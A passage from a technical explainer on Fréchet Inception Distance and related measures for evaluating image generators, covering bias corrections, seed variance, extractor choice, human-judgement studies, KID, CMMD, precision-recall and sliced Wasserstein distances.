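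The bias is a sum of terms in $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on, and $K/n$ is only the first. Extrapolation of order $k$ extends Chong and Forsyth's idea by removing the first $k$ terms, so a straight line removes one and a quadratic curve removes two. Chen and colleagues also give larger samples more weight when fitting the curve, because the values from those samples scatter less. They call this version VALE, for variance-aware linear extrapolation.

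Relative Taylor debiasing (RTD) works differently. Suppose one wants the square of an unknown average. Squaring the average of a sample gives a value that is too high, for the reason the coin example showed. But if one splits the sample in two and multiplies the average of one half by the average of the other, the two errors are independent and cancel on average. RTD applies this to the covariance term:

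1. Use part of the images, the pilot sample, for a rough estimate of the covariance matrix.
2. Write the true distance as the distance for this rough estimate plus a series of corrections.
3. Estimate each correction by combining averages from separate batches of the remaining images.
4. Stop the series when the remaining corrections are negligible.

Chen and colleagues disclose that they found this method with the help of a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro.

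They also proved that no method can beat RTD by more than a constant factor. The proof uses two Gaussians whose variances differ so slightly that no one can reliably tell them apart from a sample smaller than a certain multiple of $d$. But the small differences add up over all the features, so the two Gaussians are at clearly different distances from the reference. A method that estimated the distance accurately from a sample that small could reliably tell the two Gaussians apart, which is impossible.

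### Tests of the corrected estimates

With artificial Gaussian data, the true distance is known. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, and the true distance was 5.

| Method | Average of 50 estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 37.86 | 0.01 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | −9.13 | 0.03 |
| Extrapolation of order 2 | 6.92 | 0.03 |
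| Extrapolation of order 3 | 4.75 | 0.04 |
| RTD | 4.90 | 0.12 |

The plug-in estimate was almost the same on every run but wrong by 33. The straight-line fit overcorrected, giving a negative distance, which is impossible. It probably failed because its smallest samples had only 5,000 points, equal to the number of features, and the later terms of the bias are large at that size. The experiment was a deliberately hard case, with equal variances in every direction.

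The ImageNet experiment used the seven generators mentioned above, which included GANs and two newer types. Chen and colleagues made 550,000 images with each. They used the first 300,000 to compute the standard and tune the methods, and split the rest into five test blocks of 50,000. The table gives the average error in FID.

| Images | Plug-in | Straight line | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
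| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

All three corrections were far more accurate than the plug-in estimate at 50,000 images. The straight-line correction removed most of the error, and VALE matched its 50,000-image accuracy with only 10,000 images. RTD was the most accurate at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000. Its series of corrections works only if the pilot estimate of the covariance matrix is reasonably close to the true matrix, and 10,000 images are probably too few for that.

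The standard in this table is itself an RTD estimate, which could favour RTD. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at 50,000 images against two other standards, the plug-in estimate and the straight-line extrapolation, both computed from 300,000 images. RTD still had the lowest average error. However, they tuned VALE on other images from the same seven generators, so it may do less well on a new generator.

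They recommend RTD for 50,000 images and VALE of order 2 for smaller samples. The calculations took at most about 2 seconds on their computers, far less time than it takes to generate the images. But corrected values are not comparable with the plug-in values in older papers, which are typically higher because they include the bias.

### Training the same model again

These corrections improve the FID estimate for one trained generator, but researchers usually want to know whether one training method is better than another. The network starts training from random settings and sees the photographs in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same method produces a different generator when the seed changes.

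In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies with the random seed. They trained the same model 25 times on ImageNet with different seeds. The model was a SiT, a type of generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. They then generated images from each trained model with 10 different sampling seeds, which gave 250 FIDs.

FID values ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, although only the seeds differed. For a single trained model, the standard deviation between sampling seeds was 0.137, or about 0.4% of the FID. The standard deviation between the averages of the 25 models was 0.438, or about 1.3%. Retraining therefore changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images did. Error bars in papers usually cover only the variation from generating new images, and generating more images from one model does not reduce the variation from retraining.

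Dufour and colleagues also varied the sources of chance in training one at a time:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Random noise added during training | 0.336 |
| Starting settings of the network | 0.294 |
| Order of the photographs | 0.221 |
| Nothing (same seed) | 0.047 |

Training a SiT adds fresh random noise to the photographs at every step, and this noise had the largest effect. The last row is a control in which the models had the same seed. They still came out slightly different, because computers that share the work don't always add up numbers in the same order, but this changed FID less than generating new images did.

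Larger models and longer training did little to reduce the standard deviation, which stayed at around 1% to 2% of the FID. Tuning the guidance, which controls how strongly the generator steers each picture towards the requested class, helped more. When Dufour and colleagues tuned it separately for every combination of seeds, the average FID fell to 7.42 and the standard deviation between models fell to 0.67%. The ranking of the models also changed, with 8 of the 25 moving by at least five places, so the best seed without guidance may not be the best with it.

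Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting results for several training seeds. A larger gap can also be inconclusive, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single training run, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%. If the values follow a bell curve, two runs of an identical method will differ by more than 1.3% about half the time. With one run per method, the gap would have to be about 3.5% to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With five seeds per method, it would have to be roughly 1.6%. These figures come from one family of generators on one collection of photographs, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere.

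The training seed matters less to someone choosing between two finished generators. The relevant uncertainty is then the 0.4% from generating new images, plus any remaining difference in bias.

### Errors that more images don't remove

Differences in image preparation change the true distance as well as the estimate. In Parmar and colleagues' tests, PyTorch's resizing function and JPEG compression each shifted FID by far more than the bias of 0.63 at 50,000 images, although that bias figure comes from ImageNet. Neither extrapolation nor RTD would undo such a shift, because both remove only the error from a limited sample.

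Comparing FIDs across seeds doesn't reveal a resizing fault. Dufour and colleagues computed all their FIDs with the same code, so such a fault would have affected every value similarly and hardly changed the spread.

A developer who uses a shared reference mean and covariance can test for a mismatch by running the same photographs that produced those statistics through their own code. The FID between the two sets of statistics should be zero apart from rounding, with no allowance for finite-sample bias, because both come from the same photographs. A clearly larger value points to a difference in the files, the resizing or the network.

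## Does a lower value mean better images?

If two generators are scored with the same code and enough images, the one with a clearly lower FID has Inception features whose mean and covariance are closer to those of the reference photographs. Its images are better only if those features capture what people notice in a picture and the goal is to produce images that resemble the reference photographs.

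### What the features keep and discard

Inception-v3 was trained to tell the ImageNet classes apart, so fur, feathers and wheels strongly affect the 2,048 numbers. The network can discard details that don't help distinguish any class without classifying images less accurately. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, so training didn't require the network to distinguish a well-formed face from a slightly crooked one.

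Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a lower value means better images. They argue that the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes, because the network computes its class scores from them in a single step, as weighted sums. Earlier experiments had shown that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. The pooling layer averages over positions, so a picture with the right textures in the wrong places could have features close to those of a normal one.

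To find which parts of an image most affect FID, the team added one image to a set of 49,999 generated ones and calculated how strongly FID responds to changes in each part of the added image. In generated images of faces, the most influential areas were typically outside the face. They coincided with the object to which the network assigned the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In images of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the influential areas covered the animal much better. As a check, the team added noise to half of each image's pixels, and FID rose more when the noise was in the more influential half.

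### Matching the classes alone

If FID depends this much on ImageNet classes, matching the classes should lower it even when the generator stays the same. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2 on five datasets. They recorded the most likely class of each of 50,000 real images and counted the images in each class. Then they drew generated images, discarding any whose class already had enough, until the counts matched. This lowered FID by 8% to 11%.

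In a stronger version, they generated five times as many candidate images as they needed and gave each one a weight. They optimized the weights to make FID as small as possible, then drew the final set using the weights as probabilities, all without changing the generator.

| Collection | FID, random images | FID, classes matched | FID, weights adjusted | Change in CLIP distance, weights adjusted |
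|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −5% |

The last column uses the same Fréchet formula with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, not on ImageNet classes. For the faces, FID fell by 66%, which would normally count as a major breakthrough, but the CLIP distance hardly moved. The team saw no clear improvement in random samples either. Realistic and obviously flawed pictures appeared in roughly equal proportions among both the highest and the lowest weights. The team judged this by eye, without a panel of raters, so a slight real improvement is possible.

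The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator contains a network pre-trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, but its faces had many more distortions. An earlier human preference study had also favoured StyleGAN2, and StyleGAN2 also had a much lower CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that class information leaked from the pre-trained network into the generator. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two GANs also differ in design.

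### How FID compares with human judgement

Results from one GAN may not be typical. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed images from 41 generators to more than 1,000 paid participants, who gave 207,000 answers. Thirteen of the generators made CIFAR-10 pictures, eleven ImageNet pictures, nine faces and eight bedrooms. They included both GANs and diffusion models, the latter of which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

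Each test covered one generator and had at least 25 participants. Each participant practised on 40 images, then judged 200 more, half of them real, one at a time and without a time limit. They labelled each image "real" or "fake" and then saw the correct answer. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more realistic images, and 50% means people are guessing.

Salimans and colleagues found that such feedback changed their annotators' results drastically. Stein and colleagues gave this feedback from the first practice image. In their preliminary runs, error rates didn't differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test.

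Six of the eleven ImageNet generators show the pattern:

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |

DiT-XL-2 and StyleGAN-XL have almost the same FID, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes telling DiT-XL-2's images from real ones. ADM's images looked far more realistic than StyleGAN-XL's, even though its FID is four times as high. On bedroom images, a diffusion model with an FID of 2.20 had an error rate of 38.7%, while a GAN with an FID of 2.23 had an error rate of 14.2%. Diffusion models had significantly higher error rates than every other type of model on three of the four image collections, and were level with GANs on the fourth, which contained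 faces.

If a lower FID means better images, then of any two generators on the same collection, the one with the lower FID should have the higher human error rate. The published values also let us count how many pairs fit this pattern. The last two columns repeat the count for pairs in which one FID is at least twice the other.

| Collection | All pairs | As expected | Pairs with FID doubled | As expected |
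|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 36 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| Bedrooms | 28 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 55 | 25 | 23 | 8 |

On CIFAR-10, FID does very well. Its pictures are tiny, and the FIDs of its generators ranged from 1.8 to 48, so many comparisons were easy. On ImageNet and bedrooms, tossing a coin would have done about as well, even where one FID was double the other. (Some of the human differences are small enough to be chance.)

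One generator, a version of DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance, accounts for 8 of the 15 failures in the bottom row. It had the highest human error rate on ImageNet, 33.0%, and the highest FID, 17.24. Part of that high FID is justified, because its images within each class are much alike. If we exclude pairs that include this generator, the more realistic images have the lower FID in 8 of the remaining 15 pairs.

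This raises the possibility that diffusion models in general do worse on FID because their images are less varied, which FID measures and the error rate doesn't. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. Within an ImageNet class, it averaged 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for DiT-XL-2 and 5.6 for the guided version. GigaGAN's Vendi scores were further from those of the real photographs than most diffusion models' were, yet its FID was lower than all but one of theirs. A lack of variety therefore explains the guided model's FID but not those of diffusion models in general.

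### DINOv2 features in place of Inception features

Stein and colleagues then kept the Fréchet formula but compared nine feature extractors. They recommended DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. It learned largely by predicting the features of one view of an image from another view of it. A network can't do this well by recognising a single object such as a seat belt. Maps of the influential areas showed that DINOv2 responded to the overall structure of a picture as well as to its main objects.

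With DINOv2 features, the distance followed the human error rates much more closely, and the disadvantage for diffusion models mostly disappeared. A large version of CLIP also did well. SwAV, which other researchers had proposed as a replacement for Inception, did relatively poorly, so training a network without labels does not guarantee a good extractor. With the same extractor, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically. This suggests that the disagreement with people comes more from the extractor than from the formula.

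DINOv2 also needed fewer images. In a test with one generator, 20,000 images gave the same relative error as 50,000 did with Inception features.

The human ratings helped to select DINOv2 from the nine candidates, so ratings of new generators would test the recommendation more fairly. The guided DiT-XL-2 still scored very well despite its lack of variety, and Stein and colleagues concede that the DINOv2 distance puts more weight on realism. They also leave open whether the DINOv2 distance suits medical or astronomical images.

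FID is still in use. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the Fréchet distance as a de facto standard, and the 2026 study of training seeds by Dufour and colleagues used FID throughout. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) reports FID as its main measure and the DINOv2 distance as a check. None of these papers reports how many research groups have switched from FID to other measures.

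### Splitting the distance into directions

With any extractor, a single number doesn't show which differences between the two sets produced it. Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space.

They start from the cheapest movement between the two Gaussians, known as the optimal transport map. It gives each point $x$ of the real Gaussian the displacement

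$$\Delta=m_2+T(x-m_1)-x$$

A direction is a vector $w$ of length 1, and $w^\top\Delta$ is the distance that the point moves along it. The share of the direction is the average square of this movement:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\Delta)^2\big]$$

Now take as many mutually perpendicular directions $w_1,w_2,\dots$ as there are features, which is 2,048 for FID. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of any displacement is the sum of the squared movements along these directions. Averaging over all points gives

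$$\sum_k \mathrm{FD}(w_k)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2=\mathrm{FD}$$

The shares therefore add up to the Fréchet distance. In the earlier example, where one set has variances 4 and 1 and the other has variances 1 and 1, points moved only along the first feature. That feature has a share of 2, which is the whole distance, and the second has a share of 0. If we use the two diagonals as directions instead, each has a share of 1, so the split depends on the directions even though the total stays the same.

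Lee and Kim choose directions by their share of the distance. The first has the largest share, and each later one has the largest share among directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix $M=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$, in decreasing order of share.

A direction's share of the total distance can differ from the distance computed along that direction alone. In the earlier example with correlations of 0 and 0.6, each feature has the same mean and variance in both sets, so its separate distance is zero. But points have to move to create the correlation, and each feature contributes about 0.10 to the total of 0.205.

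### One direction in Stable Diffusion's FID

Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that makes pictures from text. The reference was COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and the model made one picture for each of 30,000 captions. Using more sampling steps reduces the numerical error in each picture. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the pictures scored higher on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. But FID rose too, so by that measure the pictures got worse.

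At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24.0% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. If all 2,048 directions contributed equally, each would account for about 0.05%.

A direction in Inception features has no name, so Lee and Kim built a dictionary of 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness, crowds and simplicity of composition. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs that fitted it best and the 10% that fitted it worst. They took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then looked for a combination of a few concepts that closely matched the direction with the largest share.

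Two thirds of the rise in FID came from one direction, simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes with many objects to plain pictures of one subject. The generated pictures lay towards the plain end. With more steps they moved further that way, and the gap between the averages grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations.

Three details of the paper qualify this result:

- The name fits only partly. The best combination of concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simplicity concept's own direction carried 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the rise.
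- The direction is almost exactly the line between the two averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The mean term always lies along one line, so a large gap in the averages will produce a dominant direction whatever its meaning.
- Two thirds refers to the net rise. The shares of roughly the first 440 directions together rose by 1.62 times as much as FID did, and the remaining directions fell by enough to cancel the excess.

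Lee and Kim repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2 features. The leading direction was again related to simplicity and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. The concepts described it less well, with a cosine similarity of 0.41.

If this reading is right, the rise in FID correctly measured a growing difference from COCO. COCO photographs are cluttered, the generated pictures are plainer, and extra steps made them plainer still while improving them in other respects. A person who wants a clean picture of one dog may well prefer the version with the higher FID.

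### How the choice of reference photographs matters

The same change to a generator could therefore raise FID against one reference set and lower it against another. Lee and Pak tested this in May 2026. For each of six reference sets, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings between 15 and 50 steps, using captions from that set. They then fitted one straight line of FID against the number of steps and another against ImageReward for each set. A negative slope means that FID improves as the images improve.

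They also described each reference set with two numbers, density and effective rank. Density is higher when the features of the set's images lie close together. They computed it from each image's distance to its 80th nearest neighbour and put the result on a logarithmic scale. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features spread.

| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
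|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet (objects) | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney pictures) | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| Flickr30K (captioned photographs) | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises |

The slopes differed between the sets by far more than chance would explain. Density accounted for 71% of the variation in the slopes against steps, and effective rank for 66%. But the table has only two sets of faces and four broader sets, so anything that separates faces from other pictures would explain much of the variation. Among the four broader sets, neither measure predicts the trend. MJHQ-30K and Flickr30K have the same effective rank, but FID is nearly flat on one and rises on the other.

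Lee and Pak then replaced the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance, and separately replaced Inception features with DINOv2 features. In both cases, the slopes still differed significantly between reference sets. The trend in the DINOv2 distance therefore also depends on the reference set, but this test doesn't show that the distance gets worse on COCO as the images improve.

Lee and Kim's later analysis of the same six sets suggests why. In Inception features, extra steps moved the average of the generated pictures in a similar direction for every set. This was towards the reference images for the two face sets and away from them for the other four. Using another extractor or formula changes how this movement is measured, but the reference stays the same.

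All of this evidence comes from one generator and one sampling method. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may handle some subjects better than others, which could also affect the slopes. They suggest using FID with concentrated sets such as FFHQ, or publishing the two descriptive numbers alongside FID. But FFHQ isn't a safe choice for comparing generators of different designs. On FFHQ, Projected FastGAN matched StyleGAN2, and the lower FID went with the more realistic faces in only 24 of 36 pairs.

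### The case for keeping FID

Researchers have reported FID since 2017, so a new generator's value can be compared with nearly a decade of results, a record no newer measure has. The usefulness of that record depends on whether the old values can be reproduced. Stein and colleagues recomputed many of them, and some matched closely, such as 1.87 compared with a published 1.85 for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10. For the diffusion model LDM on faces, they obtained 8.11 compared with a published 4.98, and they couldn't find the reason for the difference.

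The FID also depends on the copy of Inception-v3 used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 generator at 5.30 with the official TensorFlow version of the network and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. The long record of FID values is therefore most useful when the old generators or their images are still available and can be scored again with the same code.

FID ranks generators fairly when the differences are very large. The only face generator with an FID above 10 had a value of 34.88, and people found its faces the least realistic. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also consider large values a reliable sign of failed training, and they find FID highly dependable for following the progress of a training run. Among the better ImageNet generators, though, ADM and StyleGAN-XL differed fourfold in FID, and the one with the lower value made the worse images.

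Comparisons between versions of one design should be safer, because both versions are likely to reproduce the ImageNet classes about equally well. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that when tuning a model's settings lowers its FID, the images generally get better, but they base this on the experience of people who had trained over 10,000 generators between them, not on a controlled study. The number of sampling steps is one such setting, yet on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, choosing it by the lowest FID would have meant choosing images with lower ImageReward scores. ImageReward only predicts what people prefer, so someone tuning a generator this way would still have to look at the images.

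## What do the alternative distances measure?

FID combines a feature extractor with a distance between two sets of features, and researchers can change either one separately. Stein and colleagues replaced the Inception extractor with DINOv2 and kept the Fréchet formula. The kernel inception distance keeps the Inception features but uses a different formula, and CMMD changes both.

A better distance doesn't make up for unsuitable features. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generators for medical images, credits CMMD with an unbiased estimate that needs few images. But CMMD uses features from CLIP, which was trained on everyday pictures, so they are inadequate for assessing anatomical detail.

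### Average similarity within and between sets

If two sets of points come from the same distribution, a point is on average as similar to the members of the other set as to the other members of its own. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two distributions depart from this balance. It needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

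$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The squared MMD between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$.

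The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition that compares averages over a family of functions, much as Heusel and colleagues did when they derived FID. The kernel defines the family, with a limit on the functions' size, and the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under $P$ and its average under $Q$. Bińkowski and colleagues also give the function that produces this difference. Its value at any point is proportional to the point's average similarity to $P$ minus its average similarity to $Q$, so it shows where one distribution is more concentrated than the other.

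With $m$ points from $P$ and $n$ from $Q$, the usual estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=1$, points that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.607, points 2 apart have 0.135, and points 3 apart have 0.011. Suppose the real points are 0 and 1 and the generated points are 2 and 3. Each set contains one pair, with a gap of 1, so the average similarities within the two sets add up to 1.213. The four pairs between the sets have gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2, and their average similarity is 0.222. The estimate is $1.213-2\times0.222=0.769$.

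Now suppose the real points are 0 and 2 and the generated points are 1 and 3, so the sets overlap. The averages within the sets add up to 0.271, and the average between the sets is 0.458. The estimate is $0.271-2\times0.458=-0.645$.

An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself can't. When the true distance is zero, the estimate has to fall below zero on some samples to balance those on which it is too high. The sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1, because including it would make the estimate too high on average. It would raise the two results to 1.16 and 0.22. Without it, every term comes from two separate draws, so the estimate is right on average at any sample size, which isn't possible for an estimate of FID.

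### The kernel inception distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the kernel inception distance (KID) in the same 2018 paper that examined FID's bias. It is the squared MMD between Inception features, with the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\top}y+1\right)^3$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $x^\top y$ is the sum of the products of matching features. With a single feature, one can multiply out the cube and collect the terms:

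$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=3(\mathbb{E}x-\mathbb{E}y)^2+3(\mathbb{E}x^2-\mathbb{E}y^2)^2+(\mathbb{E}x^3-\mathbb{E}y^3)^2$$

KID therefore compares the averages of the features, of their squares and of their cubes. The cubes make it sensitive to skew, which FID ignores. Any two distributions that agree on all three averages have a KID of zero. This is true of the coin that counts as +1 or −1 and the bell curve, which both have averages of 0, 1 and 0. Their fourth powers differ, averaging 1 for the coin and 3 for the bell curve. The Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ gives a squared MMD of about 0.044 for the same pair.

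KID also gives little weight to some differences that it can detect in principle. With $d$ features, its terms for differences in the first, second and third moments have weights of $3/d$, $3/d^2$ and $1/d^3$. For 2,048 uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, raising every mean by 0.1 adds about 0.03 to KID, but raising every variance by 0.1 adds only about 0.000015.

*What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026), a one-author paper that also proposes a rival measure, found in simulations that KID can miss a small reduction in spread. With 100 Gaussian features and 1,000 samples per set, a test based on FID detected a 5% reduction in 75% of trials, while one based on KID detected it in 8%, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

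KID's main practical advantage over FID is that its estimates are unbiased. In the comparison of CIFAR-10's training and test photographs that exposed FID's bias, KID was essentially zero with only 2,000 images. Comparing every pair of images takes time proportional to $n^2d$, so Bińkowski and colleagues suggest averaging several estimates from small samples. In their experiments, they used 100 samples of 1,000 images. KID and FID ranked their eight GANs trained on bedroom photographs in the same order.

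### CMMD and the choice of bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) illustrated the advantage by comparing a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions with four clusters that moved steadily apart while their overall mean and covariance stayed the same. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero while the MMD rose at every step.

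Their measure, CMMD, is the squared MMD between CLIP features, with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 10. They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. They tested it on two versions of Muse, a generator that builds a picture from text over several rounds of refinement. One version ran all its rounds, and the other stopped early. Three raters compared the two versions' pictures for each of 1,633 text prompts, and at least two had to agree for a version to win.

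| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Only CMMD gave a better score to the version that people preferred. KID also uses an MMD but scored the wrong version better, which suggests that the features mattered more than the distance. The published comparison doesn't include a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, so it can't confirm or rule this out.

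The bandwidth gives another reason to credit CLIP. The CLIP vectors all have length 1 (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*), so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4. With a bandwidth of 10, the kernel therefore never falls below $e^{-4/200}$, or about 0.98. Over this range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so CMMD is roughly ten times the squared distance between the two mean vectors. In practice, this makes CMMD close to the mean term of a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, and differences in spread or shape affect it very little. Jayasumana and colleagues report that changing the bandwidth did not significantly affect the overall trends.

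For other kinds of difference, the bandwidth can decide the result. Hao Chen replaced up to half of a set of real feature vectors with slightly altered copies of vectors from the same set, then restored the original mean and covariance. A generator that makes near-duplicates would produce a similar pattern. FID, KID and a test using a Gaussian kernel had almost no correlation with the share of copies when the kernel's bandwidth was the median distance between points, a common default. With a bandwidth about a sixth as wide, the Gaussian test's correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98. The wider kernel gives near-copies and ordinary neighbours almost the same similarity.

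### Precision and recall

FID, KID and CMMD stay the same if one swaps the real and the generated images. They therefore can't show whether a generator's images are too varied or too much alike. The guidance setting of DiT-XL-2 can cause either fault. Hao Chen generated 500 images per class at four strengths of guidance, with these results for one ImageNet class:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
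|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The FIDs are high partly because 500 images is a small sample. The weakest guidance, 1, and the strongest, 8, have almost the same FID, but precision and recall show that they fail in opposite ways. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. At a guidance of 1, most generated images don't resemble real ones. At 8, most do, but they cover only a small part of the variety in the real images.

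*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and others, 2019) proposes using balls in feature space to decide whether generated and real images resemble each other. Each real point gets a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real points, usually with $k=3$. Precision is the share of generated points that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real points that lie in at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated points. Increasing $k$ enlarges every ball, so it cannot lower precision or recall.

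*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced two variants, density and coverage, which use only the balls around real points. Density is the average number of these balls that a generated point lies in, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of the balls that contain at least one generated point.

For example, let the real points be 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and let $k=1$. Every real ball then has a radius of 1. One generator gives points near the lower cluster only, and another scatters its points over the whole range:

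| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 6, 11.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The second generator's recall is misleadingly high. The generated points are 5.5 apart, so the balls around them are large enough to cover every real point, even though the generator produced nothing close to 2 or 10. Coverage is lower because it uses balls around the real points, which are the same size for every generator.

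*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case of this fault, a generator that can produce only copies of the two training photographs that are farthest apart. Precision is 1 because both images are real photographs. With $k=1$, the ball around each image reaches the other. This radius is the largest distance between any two training photographs, so the balls cover the whole training set and recall is also 1. Coverage would normally be close to zero, because two images can lie in only a few of the small balls around real points.

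A single unusual real photograph can also distort precision. Its neighbours are far away, so its ball is large and may contain poor generated images. *Rarity Score* (2022) describes density as more robust to such outliers. The outlier's ball adds only one to the count, while a generated image in a crowded region lies in many balls.

But density can rise when a generator's images become less varied. When Hao Chen restricted StyleGAN2 to increasingly typical faces, density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. It is therefore best to read density together with coverage or recall. None of the four metrics directly measures whether a generator produces each kind of image in the right proportion. If half of the real photographs show cats, a generator that makes 95% dogs and 5% cats could still have high precision and recall, as long as its few cats are varied enough.

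### Sliced Wasserstein distances

A sliced Wasserstein distance avoids both the long search for the optimal matching and the need to fit Gaussians. It reduces the vectors to single numbers, which can be matched optimally by sorting both sets and pairing them in order from lowest to highest.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, applied this idea to Inception features. They named their measure the Monge inception distance after Gaspard Monge, the French mathematician who posed the problem of moving material at the lowest cost in 1781. For two sets of $n$ images, the calculation is as follows:

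1. Pick a random direction in feature space, which is a vector of length 1.
2. Project every feature vector onto this direction, which gives one number per image.
3. Sort the numbers in each set and pair them by rank.
4. Average the squared gaps between the pairs.
5. Repeat for $M$ directions, average the results and multiply by $3d$.

As a formula,

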